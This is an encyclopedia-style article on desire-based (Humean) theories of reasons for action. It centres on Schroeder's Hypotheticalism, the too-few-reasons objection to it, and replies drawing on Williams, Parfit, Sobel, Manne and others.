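# Desire-Based Theories of Reasons and the Too-Few-Reasons Objection

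## Reasons for action and the idea that desires explain them

A reason for action is a consideration that counts for or against doing something. Rain is a reason to take an umbrella, and a friend's illness is a reason to visit her. According to desire-based theories, every such consideration is a reason only because of something the person wants, likes or cares about. On this view, rain is a reason to take an umbrella for people who would rather stay dry. The general view is called the Humean theory of reasons, after the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, who loosely inspired it. Its best-known difficulty concerns morality. If torturing children is wrong, there seems to be a reason for everybody not to do it, including people who do not care, and critics conclude that desire-based theories allow for too few reasons.

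### Normative reasons and motives

Two cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) help to distinguish normative reasons from motivating reasons. Suppose a Chancellor introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity counts in favour of it, and so is a normative reason for her to introduce it, even if she never thinks of it. A corrupt Chancellor's motivating reason, the consideration in the light of which she acts, might instead be that the tax will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. If an honest Chancellor acts to reduce obesity, the fact that the tax will do so is both her normative and her motivating reason.

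The other case is Shakespeare's Othello, who kills Desdemona because he believes that she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity moves him to act, but his belief in it, a fact about his mind, explains the killing. Nothing he has in view favours the killing, since Desdemona has been faithful, and infidelity would hardly favour murder anyway. In the debate over desire-based theories, "reason" without an adjective means a normative reason, a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not it moves anyone to act.

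Most philosophers take normative reasons to be facts, so people can be wrong about which reasons they have. In *Internal and External Reasons*, Bernard Williams (1979) imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the stuff in front of him is gin, when it is petrol. Williams concluded that the man has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he has one and drinking it would be rational given his false belief. A person may also have a reason without knowing it, because she is unaware of the fact that would move her. Many writers call reasons that depend on the facts "objective" and those that depend on a person's beliefs "subjective". The Humean theory concerns objective reasons.

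### Weight, and what one ought to do

A reason for an action need not settle whether to do it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons*, Sarah has promised to visit her mother, which is a reason to go, but she would find it more restful to stay at home, which is a reason not to. If she is only a little tired, the promise outweighs the rest she would get. A reason's weight is how strongly it counts for or against an action when reasons conflict.

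Some facts affect our reasons without having any weight of their own. If Sarah's mother had forced her to make the promise, the coercion might not be a reason to do anything, but it could stop the promise from being a reason. Philosophers call such a fact a condition, and they call a fact that makes another reason heavier or lighter a modifier.

The Balancing View is the common account of how reasons for and against an action determine what a person ought to do. As Kiesewetter (2024) states it in *Exclusionary Reasons and the Balancing View of Ought*, a person ought to do something if and only if her reasons for doing it, taken together, are weightier than her reasons for any alternative. This is the all-things-considered "ought", which takes into account moral, prudential and all other reasons. A person who fails to do what she ought in this sense is at fault unless she has an excuse.

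The mention of alternatives matters because a reason for one action can compete with a reason for another without being a reason against it. Suppose someone can collect a concert ticket at counter A or counter B, but not both. Her reason for going to A is no reason against going to B, since all that matters is getting the ticket. If only reasons against an action could compete with the reasons for it, nothing would compete with her reason for going to B, so she ought to go to B in particular, which is plainly wrong. If reasons for alternatives also count as competitors, her reasons for going to A and to B tie, so she ought to go to one of the counters, and it is up to her which.

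The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that weighing reasons doesn't always settle what we ought to do, because some reasons are reasons to disregard others. In his example, Colin has promised his wife to consider only their son's interests when deciding on the boy's schooling. Paying for a private school would keep Colin in his job and prevent him from writing a book he very much wants to write. On a common reading of Raz, Colin ought to ignore the book even if it would tip the balance, in which case he ought to act on the weaker reasons overall. Kiesewetter replies that such cases don't refute the Balancing View.

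### Ronnie and Bradley

The case that now dominates discussion of the Humean theory comes from Mark Schroeder, who presents it most fully in *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons* (2007). Ronnie and Bradley are both invited to a party tonight where there will be dancing. Ronnie loves to dance, while Bradley can't stand it. The fact that there will be dancing is therefore a reason for Ronnie to go and a reason for Bradley to stay away.

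Something must account for the difference, and the only difference in the story is in what the two men are like. Schroeder does not insist at this point on a particular psychological feature. It might be what they like, want, care about or value, what they take pleasure in, or even what they believe to be worth having. These usually go together, and we cannot separate them in a simple case. He asks only for agreement that some such feature explains Ronnie's reason, in the sense of being at least part of why he has it. For example, Ronnie's liking to dance is part of why the dancing is a reason for him.

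The case concerns objective reasons. A third character, Freddie, also likes to dance, and he has heard that there will be dancing tonight, whereas Ronnie has not. Both have an objective reason to go, although Ronnie doesn't know about his. Freddie has a reason that Ronnie lacks only if "reason" is used in the subjective sense.

The Humean theory of reasons generalizes from Ronnie. It holds that every normative reason a person has is explained partly by one of her desires, or a similar psychological state, in the same way that Ronnie's liking for dancing explains his reason. Schroeder (2010), in *Précis of Slaves of the Passions*, a summary of his 2007 book, calls this a parity thesis. A person can accept it without a settled view of exactly how Ronnie's psychology gives him his reason. She need only hold that, however it works for him, it works that way for everyone and for every reason.

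Schroeder, in *The Humean Theory of Reasons*, distinguishes two versions of the Humean theory. The Broad version leaves open which psychological state explains reasons, while on the Narrow version it is desire in the traditional philosophical sense. Schroeder thinks there is an excellent case that Hume himself was not a Humean in either sense. Most of the literature uses "desire" for whatever non-normative state of mind a given theory takes to explain reasons, such as wanting, liking or caring. Williams used the word even more broadly. For him a person's "desires", in the formal sense, could include patterns of emotional reaction, personal loyalties, dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways, and long-term projects.

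Someone can accept that Ronnie's reason depends on his tastes without being a Humean. Al has promised to meet Rose for lunch at the diner, and Andy has promised to visit his sick mother in hospital. At noon Al has a reason to go to the diner and Andy has a reason to go to the hospital, and this difference seems to come from their promises, regardless of their tastes. A critic of the Humean theory can therefore hold that tastes are one of several sources of difference in people's reasons. The Humean holds that a desire, or something like it, also helps explain Al's and Andy's reasons.

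### Views that are easy to confuse with it

The Humean theory of motivation holds that nobody acts without a desire, because beliefs alone are not enough to move someone to act. *Reasons for Action* (2008), Stephen Finlay and Schroeder's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on internal and external reasons, states this theory separately from the Humean theory of reasons and shows how philosophers have tried to get from one to the other. If a consideration can be a reason for someone only if it could motivate her, and only a desire can motivate, then her having a reason seems to require her having a desire.

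That argument needs its first premise, which a person can reject while still accepting the theory of motivation. Williams took an example from Henry James's story of Owen Wingrave, whose family urge him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Someone who thinks that all action needs a desire could still agree with the family that Owen has a reason to enlist, adding only that he will never act on it unless he acquires a new desire. A Humean about reasons would disagree with the family unless enlisting would serve something Owen already cares about, whether or not he sees the connection.

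In Finlay and Schroeder's formulation, the Humean theory also holds that the desire is the "source" of the reason. Even if people always had a desire to match each of their reasons, that would not show that the desires are the source, because they might instead come from the reasons. A sensible person might see that there is a reason to help and therefore come to want to.

The Humean theory differs from egoism, which holds that all of a person's reasons come from her own good. In the Humean theory, the desire has to belong to the person whose reason it is, but it can be a desire for anything, including somebody else's recovery or the survival of a language she doesn't speak. Williams wrote that the projects which give people reasons need not be egoistic. A person may also have no desire for what is good for her. Williams considered a man who needs medicine but has no interest in preserving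 his health. He accepted that if this indifference does not rest on a false belief and would survive careful deliberation, the man has no reason, in Williams's sense, to take the medicine, however good it would be for him. He added that people are seldom in a position to know all of this about anyone, and that those who insist that the man has a reason may be assuming that at some level he must want to be well.

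The Humean theory is an account of what makes something a reason, not advice to do what one most wants. A person can have a reason to do something without its being the case that he ought to do it, since, as Williams observed, he may have other and stronger reasons not to. Ronnie, for example, may have an exam in the morning that he would like to pass. On the Balancing View, which Schroeder accepts, what Ronnie ought to do depends on the weights of all his reasons. Humeans disagree about whether a stronger desire always makes for a weightier reason. They can also deny that people need to think about their desires when deciding what to do. David Sobel, reviewing *Slaves of the Passions* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes the Humean view as an account of what makes claims about reasons true, not a decision procedure.

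### How desire-based theories differ among themselves

In some of these theories, including Schroeder's Hypotheticalism, a person's reasons depend on the desires she actually has. In others, they depend on the desires she would have under improved conditions, for example if she knew all the relevant facts and her desires fitted together. Sharon Street's Humean constructivism gives the central role to value judgments, and holds that a person has reason to do whatever follows from her own judgments taken together. Schroeder's theory is about what it is for something to be a reason, while Finlay's end-relational theory is about language. It holds that words such as "ought", "good" and "reason" always relate an action to some end, which speakers often leave unstated.

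### Universal reasons

Katie needs help. Her need is a reason for her neighbour or a passing stranger to help her, and, it seems, for anyone else to do so. A reason that every agent has, whatever she is like, is a universal reason. Schroeder calls such reasons "agent-neutral", but that term has a different and more contested use in debates about whether morality is only a matter of bringing about good outcomes.

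A universal reason must apply to each person "whatever she is like". If everyone now alive happened to enjoy dancing, the dancing at a party would be a reason for each of them to go, but not a universal one, because anyone who stopped enjoying dancing would no longer have that reason. A universal reason must also be a single reason that everyone shares. Every guest might have some reason to go to tonight's party, Ronnie because of the dancing and others because of the food or the company, without any one consideration being a reason for all of them.

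Schroeder also warns against confusing universal reasons with universalizable ones. The fact that Anne is Larry's infant daughter is a reason for him to take care of her. This reason is universalizable because it follows from a general principle that applies to everyone: if a child is yours, that is a reason for you to look after it. But it is not universal, because the principle gives a stranger no reason to take care of Anne, although he may have other reasons if he finds her abandoned.

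A universal reason also need not outweigh everyone's other reasons. Katie's need can be a reason for everyone to help her, even if someone whose own house is on fire ought to leave her to somebody else.

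## The objection that desire-based theories allow too few reasons

Katie's need seems to be a reason to help her, even for people with no desire that helping her would serve. The Humean theory seems to rule out such reasons, so critics conclude that it is false. Schroeder calls this the too-few-reasons objection.

### The argument

Schroeder illustrates the objection with Liz, who doesn't care about morality, about being approved of or about other people's pain. Set out in steps, the argument is:

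1. Torturing children is wrong.
2. If torturing children is wrong, everyone has a reason not to do it, whatever she is like.
3. According to the Humean theory, every reason a person has depends on one of her desires.
4. Desires are contingent, so someone like Liz could lack every desire that would give her a reason not to torture children.
5. If the Humean theory is true, then, someone could have no reason not to torture children.
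6. Since everyone does have such a reason, the Humean theory is false.

Step 2 links wrongness to reasons on the basis of two ideas. The first is that morality applies to people whatever they want. Evers (2009), in *Humean agent-neutral reasons?*, quotes Richard Joyce's observation that we condemn criminals without first finding out what they desire. Even if a criminal's crimes served his desires perfectly, we would not decide that he ought to have committed them. The second idea is that a moral requirement gives a reason to anyone it applies to. It would be strange to tell Liz that she ought not to torture children and then agree that she has no reason to refrain.

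The premise that reasons depend on desires is the Humean theory itself, so the critic only has to state it. But the objection would be less interesting if nothing could be said for the theory. Schroeder thinks the usual argument from motivation is a poor defence of it and offers another. Suppose we want to know what makes one person an ancestor of another. If Eve were everyone's ancestor, studying her would help little, because her descendants would share only what all people share. Studying Japheth would help more, because we could compare his descendants with everyone else. Similarly, we learn little about what makes something a reason for a person from reasons that everyone has, and more from cases like Ronnie and Bradley's, where one person has a reason that the other lacks.

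Al and Andy's reasons differ too, because they have made different promises. But Schroeder argues that these reasons plausibly derive from one that both men share, such as the fact that breaking a promise is a breach of trust. He thinks that Ronnie's reason does not derive from a shared reason, so if all reasons have a common explanation, Ronnie's case is the best guide to it. Schroeder admits that this argument is highly defeasible, and it does not guarantee that reasons have a common explanation. Sobel's *The Case for Stance-Dependent Reasons* (2019) likewise begins with matters of taste, such as preferring flannel pajamas to cotton ones.

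A Humean can hardly deny that desires are contingent, because that is why they can explain the difference between Ronnie and Bradley. But even if a person could lack any particular desire, it doesn't follow that she could lack all the desires that would give her a reason not to torture children, as the argument requires. In reply, Schroeder suggests that almost any desire might support such a reason. Julia Markovits resists the argument on related grounds, holding that immoral action is incoherent, but Sobel (2016) disputes this claim in *Is Subjectivism Incoherent?*

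Replacing desires with some other psychological state doesn't remove the difficulty. Whatever kind of state explains Ronnie's reason, it is implausible that everyone has a state of that kind that would give them a reason to help Katie. Schroeder therefore thinks that critics who refute only the desire-based version of the theory have not dealt with the threat to morality.

### Mackie, Harman and Foot

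Three philosophers who accepted that reasons depend on desires kept that theory and changed their view of morality instead. J. L. Mackie (1977), on one reading, held that moral claims by their nature imply that everyone has a reason to comply. Since he thought there are no such reasons, he concluded that all moral claims are false, including the claim that torturing children is wrong. This view is known as an error theory. Schroeder notes that interpreters disagree about what Mackie's argument was, but Joyce clearly endorses this one. Finlay rejects the argument's account of what moral claims mean.

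Gilbert Harman (1975) held that moral claims can be true but bind only people who have implicitly made an agreement with others, so they may not bind Liz. He kept the connection between moral requirements and reasons, but denied that the requirements apply to everybody.

Philippa Foot gave up the connection between acting wrongly and having a reason to act otherwise. In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), she compared morality with etiquette, whose rules apply even to people who don't care about them. A rude guest has broken the rules even if he has no reason to follow them. Similarly, Foot could say that Liz would be acting wrongly, though only people who care about morality have a reason to comply with it. She later abandoned this view. In *Everywhere Chimerical*, Dannenberg develops Hume's related idea that obligations come from the rules of important social practices,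 which people follow out of reverence for them. He rejects the common assumption, associated with Kant, that a genuine obligation must bind people unconditionally.

A critic uses the same premises to argue against the Humean theory. She is more confident that torturing children is wrong, that it is wrong for Liz, and that Liz has a reason not to do it than that every reason depends on a desire. Someone who is more confident of the Humean theory must choose among Mackie's, Harman's and Foot's conclusions, unless she can show that the theory allows for universal reasons.

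### Five conditions on an explanation of moral reasons

To show this, a Humean must do more than find some reason for Liz not to torture children. In *Slaves of the Passions*, Schroeder distinguishes several features that moral reasons seem to have, and Evers presses two further demands. Together they give five conditions:

1. Existence: there is a reason not to torture children.
2. Universality: every possible agent has this reason.
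3. Independence from particular desires: whichever desire we choose, a person would still have the reason if she lacked that desire.
4. Weight: the reason counts heavily for everyone.
5. Right explanation: the reason holds because of the right kind of fact.

Most desire-based theories easily meet the condition of existence. A mother who loves her child has a reason not to let anyone torture him, and most people feel enough sympathy to have a similar reason. This doesn't meet the condition of universality, because Liz feels no sympathy.

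A theory could imply that every possible agent has the same reason and still make that reason depend on one particular desire. Suppose all agents necessarily wanted to be happy, and torturing children always made the torturer less happy. Everyone would then have a reason not to torture children, but only because they wanted to be happy. The reason to help Katie doesn't seem to depend on a single desire like this, even one that every agent must have.

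A reason can survive the loss of any particular desire and still be weak. Liz might have a reason not to torture children no matter what she desires, but that reason might be so weak that her desire for an amusing evening outweighs it. The Balancing View could then imply that she ought to torture a child. Schroeder accepts that if murder is wrong, everyone must have a good reason not to commit it, and an equally good one.

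Finally, if a god necessarily existed and frustrated every desire of anyone who tortured a child, everyone with any desires would have a weighty reason not to torture children, whatever those desires were. But that reason would come from the punishment, and it ought to have something to do with the child.

The condition of right explanation is harder to state than the others, and it has milder and stricter versions. On a mild version, the fact that counts against torturing a child must be what torture does to the child, not some benefit to the person who refrains. A Humean might meet this demand by saying that the child's pain is the reason, while a desire only helps explain why it is a reason for Liz. Evers describes a stricter version, on which a person's moral reasons never depend on the content of any of her past, present or future desires. He thinks Kant, Mackie and Joyce may have had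 something like this in mind. If this stricter condition is part of the concept of a moral reason, no Humean theory can provide moral reasons, however many reasons it gives everyone and however weighty they are.

The strict version would therefore decide the question by itself. Joyce's observation about criminals gives it some support, because we seem to ignore their desires altogether when we condemn them. But this shows only that our condemnation doesn't depend on what a criminal wants. His desires may still help explain his reasons, especially if any desires would be enough to explain them. A critic who relies on the strict version needs a further argument for it.

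### Larry's daughter

The objection also arises for reasons that only some people have, such as Larry's reason to take care of his infant daughter, Anne. Suppose he has abandoned her and doesn't care what becomes of her, and looking after her wouldn't help him get anything else he wants. He still seems to have a reason to take care of her, and a stronger one than the stranger who finds her has.

A theory that explained only why everyone has a reason to help abandoned children would give Larry the same reason to help his daughter as the stranger has, but his being her father ought to make a difference. On such a theory, the stranger may even have the better reason, if he happens to be fond of children.

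Schroeder's treatment of special relationships suggests a way to connect the two cases. Everyone, including people without children, may have a reason to take care of any children they bring into the world, because those children are moral subjects who cannot provide for themselves, and their parents are responsible for their existence. Larry's reason to take care of Anne would then follow from this universal reason and the fact that he is her father. If the Humean could explain the universal reason, Larry's indifference would pose no separate problem.

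But, as Schroeder points out, the principle that people have a reason to take care of their own children doesn't entail that parents share a reason with everyone else. If there is no such reason, a Humean would have to explain directly why becoming a father gives a man who has no interest in being one a reason to take care of his child.

### Future agony

Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011) raises an objection of the same kind that doesn't involve morality. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, calls it the Agony Argument. "Subjectivism" is Parfit's name for desire-based theories. Parfit imagines that he knows some future event will cause him a period of agony, but that even after ideal deliberation he has no desire to avoid the agony. He argues that everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony, but that subjectivists must say he has none, because they derive his reasons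 from his present desires or from those he would have after deliberating. He concludes that subjectivism is false.

One might object that the case is impossible, since a state isn't agony unless the person in it strongly wants to be out of it. Parfit agrees that the person will want this once he is in agony. But he may not want it now, because people can know what they will later care about and be unmoved. Parfit's better-known example of a man who is indifferent to agony on future Tuesdays is a peculiar case of this.

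The objection is harder to dismiss than its moral counterpart. Many subjectivists have been willing to say that only some people have reason to be moral, but few would say that only some people have reason to avoid future agony. Foot's reply to the moral objection is also unavailable, because there is no requirement here that could apply to a person without giving him a reason. *Subjective Prohibitions* (2010), a blog post on Parfit's argument, claims that the objection proves more than a critic of subjectivism needs, because it counts equally against nihilists, who think that nobody has reasons to do anything. The post recommends criticizing what people should do according to subjectivism, for instance when a man wonders whether to torture a puppy. That criticism belongs to the objection that desires give people too many reasons.

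Sobel accepts that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony and argues that subjectivists can accept this too. He starts from Parfit's own account, on which agony is bad because the person dislikes the sensation, not because the sensation is bad in itself. Parfit also holds that people have no reasons to like or dislike their sensations. So the reason to escape agony depends on an attitude that the person has for no reason, which is what subjectivists say about all reasons.

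Parfit replies that dislikes are not desires, because people can want things in the future but can dislike only sensations they are having now, and because a dislike, unlike a desire, cannot be fulfilled. Sobel answers that these points only distinguish a dislike from the desire to stop having the disliked sensation, so a dislike could still be a desire of some other kind. In any case, he thinks the dispute over subjectivism has been about whether our favourable and unfavourable attitudes are the source of our reasons, and liking is plainly such an attitude.

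This accounts for a reason to escape agony once it has begun. To explain why people also have a reason to prevent agony beforehand, Sobel adds what he calls the Reasons Transfer Principle. It holds that if a person will later have a reason to get something, she now has a reason to help herself get it. A person who will be in agony next year will strongly dislike what she feels at that time, and so will have a reason to be free of it. By the principle, she has a reason now to prevent the agony, even if she does not yet care about it.

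A critic may suspect that Sobel has brought in a reason that doesn't depend on desire. He replies that the principle doesn't tell people what to care about and gives no guidance to someone who cares about nothing. It serves a person's concerns, whatever they are, while a principle that everyone has a reason to help people in distress may serve none of them. Subjectivism also doesn't require that she approve of the principle. If people's desires gave them reasons only when they wanted their desires to do so, subjectivism would be false of everyone who didn't want this.

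Thomas Nagel raised a more troubling question. If a person's reasons depend on her future concerns as well as her present ones, why don't they depend on other people's concerns too? Sobel says that a person exists through time, so her future concerns are as much hers as her present ones, while other people's concerns are not hers. Subjectivists can reasonably draw the line there, since they hold that a person's reasons come from her own attitudes.

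Sobel suggests that Parfit ruled out future desires because his real target was Williams. Williams required that a reason be able to motivate the person after sound deliberation, and a desire that she does not yet have cannot move her now. Sobel argues that this requirement cannot settle the dispute, because whether sound deliberation includes caring about one's future concerns is part of what is in dispute. If someone insists that a view with the transfer principle is no longer subjectivism, Sobel advises subjectivists to give up the name and keep the view.

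Sobel's reply is persuasive against Parfit, though he offers little support for the transfer principle beyond its intuitive appeal. He acknowledges that the principle needs more discussion where a person's present values oppose her future ones, as when a kind woman knows that she will one day want to torture people. The reply also does not help with Liz, because it transfers a person's reasons from one time in her life to another, and Liz will never mind what the child feels. Sobel says that to refute the idea that all reasons come from what people happen to favour, Parfit would need something more like the moral version of the objection.

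### Doubting the intuition, or accepting the result

Some Humeans deny that Liz has a reason, and suggest that people who think she does have misdescribed their own conviction. Williams proposed that when people say someone has a reason that nothing in his motives supports, they may mean that it would be desirable for him to act that way, or that they themselves have reason to want him to. Evers suggests that moral claims may implicitly refer to the speaker's values rather than the agent's. This would explain why we don't withdraw our condemnation of the criminal when we learn what he wants. But Evers extends the idea to claims about reasons, and takes it as an alternative to the Humean theory.

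These suggestions show that the conviction about Liz doesn't prove there is a reason that holds whatever people want. But a Humean cannot dismiss such convictions in general, since her theory begins with one, about Ronnie and Bradley. Schroeder's argument from Eve and Japheth gives Ronnie's case a special place in the search for an explanation, but it doesn't justify ignoring the others. An account of reasons has to get universal reasons right, just as an account of ancestry would be wrong if it made Eve the ancestor of only half her descendants.

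Another response is that the result is unwelcome but true. Kate Manne gives this response in "Internalism about Reasons: Sad but True?" Internalism is the view that a person's reasons depend on her motives. Manne draws on P. F. Strawson's distinction between treating someone as a person to reason with and treating her as something to manage or handle. She holds that a person's reasons are the considerations that an ideal adviser could aptly offer when reasoning with her about what to do. Suppose the adviser has talked the matter through with her exhaustively and knows that she still would not want to do the thing. Manne argues that an adviser who keeps urging it is no longer reasoning with her, so the considerations the adviser repeats are not reasons for her.

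It follows that a callous man may have no reason to treat his wife better. Manne doesn't think this makes his behaviour acceptable. Like Foot, she denies that every moral criticism must rest on a claim about the person's reasons, so she can call the behaviour terrible while accepting that reasoning with him is useless.

Her argument depends on equating what counts in favour of an action with what an adviser could aptly say to the person. A critic can reply that a man's refusal to listen shows that there is no point in telling him about his wife's suffering, not that her suffering gives him no reason to stop. Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, offers two counterexamples to Manne's view. The conditional fallacy is the mistake of explaining what is true by what would be true in certain circumstances, when those circumstances would themselves change it.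 For example, Williams's man with the petrol has a reason to check his glass, but an adviser who told him what was in it would remove that reason. Manne is aware of the difficulty and thinks a more careful account of what counts as a single conversation might deal with it.

Even if it does, her view faces a problem in Parfit's case. She means her argument to cover all reasons for action, so it implies that a man has no reason to avoid agony next year if nothing anyone said could make him want to avoid it. We can still call the callous husband cruel, but we can't criticize this man in that way, because only he will suffer.

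## How a desire explains a reason according to Hypotheticalism

Hypotheticalism, Schroeder's version of the Humean theory, rests on a definition of a reason that he gives in *Slaves of the Passions*. A fact R is a reason for a person X to do an action A if and only if, for some p:

1. X has a desire whose object is p, and
2. R is part of what explains why X's doing A promotes p.

Here p is a way things could be, such as Ronnie's dancing tonight. An action promotes p, roughly, when it makes p more likely than it would be if the person did nothing. The explanation is about which facts hold because of others, so it can be correct even if nobody gives it or understands it.

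*A New Theory of Humean Reasons?* (Bedke 2008) applies the definition to the party. X is Ronnie, R is the fact that there will be dancing, and A is going. Ronnie has a desire whose object is that he dances. Going to the party makes this more likely, partly because there will be dancing, so the dancing is a reason for him to go. It is no reason for Bradley to go, because it doesn't help explain why going would promote any desire of his. But Bradley wants to avoid dancing, and the dancing does help explain why staying at home would promote that desire.

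The definition doesn't mention Ronnie's beliefs, since it concerns objective reasons. It also implies that he has reasons to put on his dancing shoes and find the dance floor. The second clause requires only that R be part of the explanation, because the dancing alone doesn't explain why going would help. It also matters, for example, that the hosts will let him in.

### Desires as background conditions

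On this definition, Ronnie's desire is not part of his reason. Many philosophers, including critics of the Humean theory, would disagree and say that, strictly speaking, his reason is that there will be dancing and he likes to dance. Schroeder traces their position to a general principle he calls the No Background Conditions view. A background condition is a fact that is needed for a consideration to be a reason but is not part of that reason. According to the view, there are no such facts, so if R is a reason for someone only when C is true, her reason is R and C together.

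Schroeder replies that we don't accept this principle about other things. Nobody under thirty-five can be president of the United States, but being at least thirty-five is not part of the president. The comparison shows only that reasons could have background conditions, and that anyone who thinks they don't needs an argument. Schroeder also thinks a theory should make our ordinary claims about reasons literally true if it can, and we say that the dancing is Ronnie's reason. Sobel, in his review of the book, finds it just as natural to say that Ronnie's reason is that he likes dancing.

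If the Humean theory and the No Background Conditions view were both true, there could be no universal reasons. If Katie needs help, her neighbour's reason to help her would be that she needs help and that the neighbour has a certain desire, while a stranger's reason would be that she needs help and that the stranger has a certain desire. Even if their desires were exactly alike, these would be different reasons, because one includes a fact about the neighbour and the other a fact about the stranger. Everyone might still have some reason to help Katie, but no single consideration would be a reason for everyone.

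If desires are background conditions, Katie's need can be the reason for both of them, while each person's own desire explains why it is a reason for that person. More than one desire can also explain the same reason. Susan wants coffee, and she also wants to discuss an idea with other philosophers, who tend to gather where there is coffee. If the lounge has coffee, each desire explains why that is a reason for her to go there, so it would still be a reason if she lost one of these desires. A Humean can therefore consistently hold that some reasons are universal and depend on no particular desire. This doesn't show that any reasons are universal, since Liz may have no desire that makes a child's pain a reason for her.

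### What good deliberators think about

Schroeder's main argument for background conditions starts from the Deliberative Constraint: when a person is reasoning well about what to do, she is thinking about her reasons. If her desires were part of her reasons, reasoning well would involve thinking about her desires, which seems too self-absorbed. A good neighbour thinks about Katie's trouble, not about her own desire to see Katie out of it. Schroeder adds that the problem isn't special to Humeans, because everyone agrees that Ronnie's psychology helps explain his reason. Anyone who accepts both the Deliberative Constraint and the No Background Conditions view must therefore say that Ronnie should be thinking about his psychology.

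Sobel objects that people may leave their desires out of their thinking only to save time. Joe wants coffee, thinks "there is coffee at the Mill", and sets off. His reasoning is fine, but Schroeder needs to show that it would be worse if Joe also thought about his desire. If Joe reminded himself every morning that he likes coffee, Sobel's only complaint would be that this wastes time, just as it would if Joe reminded himself that water comes out of taps. Someone else working out what Joe has reason to do might well need to think about Joe's tastes. Similarly, we usually say that a spark started a fire and don't mention the oxygen, but we would mention it where sparks are common and oxygen is scarce. We learn little about what caused the fire from which factor people mention, and Sobel suspects that we learn just as little about what our reasons are from how we deliberate.

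Sobel's objection removes an argument for background conditions, but as he notes, rejecting the Deliberative Constraint doesn't commit anyone to the No Background Conditions view. The objection is more convincing in the coffee case than in Katie's, because a neighbour who dwelt on her own wishes before helping would seem to be doing something worse than wasting time. Sobel would reply that whether she is self-absorbed depends on what she wants, not on how consciously she thinks about wanting it.

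Gregory (2011), in *Slaves of the Passions? On Schroeder's New Humeanism*, argues that Hypotheticalism remains too self-absorbed even if desires are background conditions. Since background conditions affect what reasons a person has, it must be permissible to think about them. So a neighbour who wonders whether Katie's need is a reason for her may consult her own desires, and give them a special role that she gives to nobody else's. Schroeder argues later in the book that desires enable people to recognize reasons without thinking about the desires, but Gregory replies that this shows only that people needn't think about them. How damaging Gregory's objection is depends on how many desires would make Katie's need a reason. If almost any desire would, consulting her desires would always give the neighbour the same answer.

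Bedke also uses the Deliberative Constraint against Hypotheticalism in another way. Once Ronnie has reached the dance floor, he should have a reason to dance. By Hypotheticalism's definition, that reason must be a fact that helps explain why his dancing promotes his desire to dance. The fact that dancing makes it more likely that he dances can't explain itself, any more than a man's being six feet tall explains why he is six feet tall. The best remaining candidate is that by dancing he makes it the case that he dances. If Ronnie gave this answer when asked why he should dance, he would seem to be dodging the question. Yet if good deliberators think about their reasons, he should have this fact in mind, which is stranger than thinking about how much he likes dancing.

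According to Bedke, Schroeder is willing to say that a fact can trivially explain itself. Bedke replies that restating a fact doesn't explain it. If Ronnie also wants to enjoy himself, the fact that dancing is fun for him could be his reason to dance. But a Humean theory shouldn't have to rely on this further desire, since dancing might be almost the only thing Ronnie cares about. Schroeder could perhaps amend the definition to deal with actions that a person wants to do for their own sake, but such actions are hardly a marginal case, since people take means in order to do or get what they want for its own sake.

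### Is there a prior reason to do what one wants?

One seemingly obvious explanation of why desires affect people's reasons is that everyone has a reason to do what she wants, and going to the party is a way for Ronnie to do what he wants. Schroeder calls this kind of explanation the Standard Model. It starts from an action that everyone has a reason to do and points out that, for a certain person, some other action is a way of doing it. It works well for Al and Andy, who both have a reason to keep their promises but have promised different things.

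For a Humean, the Standard Model leads to a dilemma if it applies to desires as well. If a desire explains why everyone has a reason to do what she wants, the explanation is circular, because on the Standard Model that desire matters only because there is already a reason to do what one wants. If no desire explains it, this reason is an exception to the Humean theory, and a Humean who allows it has no obvious ground for refusing another exception for Katie's need. Schroeder calls the first option Incoherence and the second Chauvinism. In *Reply to Shafer-Landau, McPherson, and Dancy* (2010), he points out that theories that base reasons on value can face the same choice. If the value of knowledge gives people a reason to study only because they already have a reason to promote what is valuable, that prior reason needs an explanation too.

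Schroeder also doubts that there is a prior reason to do what one wants. Brett wants to finish his PhD in philosophy and to become a rock star. He has a reason to work on his dissertation, which is that doing so will enable him to finish his PhD, and a different reason to record an album, which is that he needs one to get a record deal. Examples like these support the claim that whenever someone wants to do something, there is some reason for her to do it. But the Standard Model requires a single fact that counts in favour of both of Brett's projects, and also of Ronnie's going to the party and Bill's hiking the Appalachian Trail.

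Schroeder cannot think what this fact could be. The answer he hears most often is that it is the fact that everyone has a reason to do what she wants. But this can't be the only reason for everyone to do what she wants, because it is true only if there is already such a reason. He admits that he has no proof that nobody will find a better answer.

### What having a reason consists in

Schroeder instead holds that a desire helps explain a reason because having such a desire is part of what it is to have a reason. He compares reasons with triangles. The Bermuda Triangle is a triangle partly because it has three sides. We don't need a further shape, shared by everything, to explain why a closed figure with three straight sides is a triangle, because that is just what a triangle is. Likewise, for the dancing to be a reason for Ronnie to go is just for it to help explain why going promotes something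 he desires. This account doesn't require a prior reason to satisfy desires, so the dilemma doesn't arise.

This definition reduces the normative to the non-normative. Facts about what people have reason to do, or ought to do, are normative. But desires are psychological states, and facts about what explains what, or about which actions make something more likely, aren't normative either. Schroeder also believes that reasons, together with non-normative facts, account for all other normative facts. If he is right, all normative facts consist in non-normative facts.

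In his reply to critics, Schroeder argues that we should want a reduction because it would explain why the normative supervenes on the non-normative. If two people and their circumstances were alike in every non-normative respect, one of them couldn't have a reason that the other lacked. Schroeder thinks that an impossibility like this needs an explanation. If having a reason consists in certain non-normative facts, people who are alike in those facts must have the same reasons. He describes this argument as suggestive, not conclusive. It also doesn't favour desires in particular, since a reduction to some other non-normative facts would explain the impossibility equally well.

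Heathwood, in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare*, considers a reduction of that kind, on which Bob's having a reason to do something is simply the fact that it would lead to knowledge. He thinks this is coherent but less plausible than a reduction to desires, because reasons seem to exert a pull on us, as desires do, while facts about what leads to knowledge seem inert. This gives Hypotheticalism only limited support. On Schroeder's theory, Ronnie has a reason to go to the party even if he hasn't heard about the dancing, and in that case the reason exerts no pull on him.

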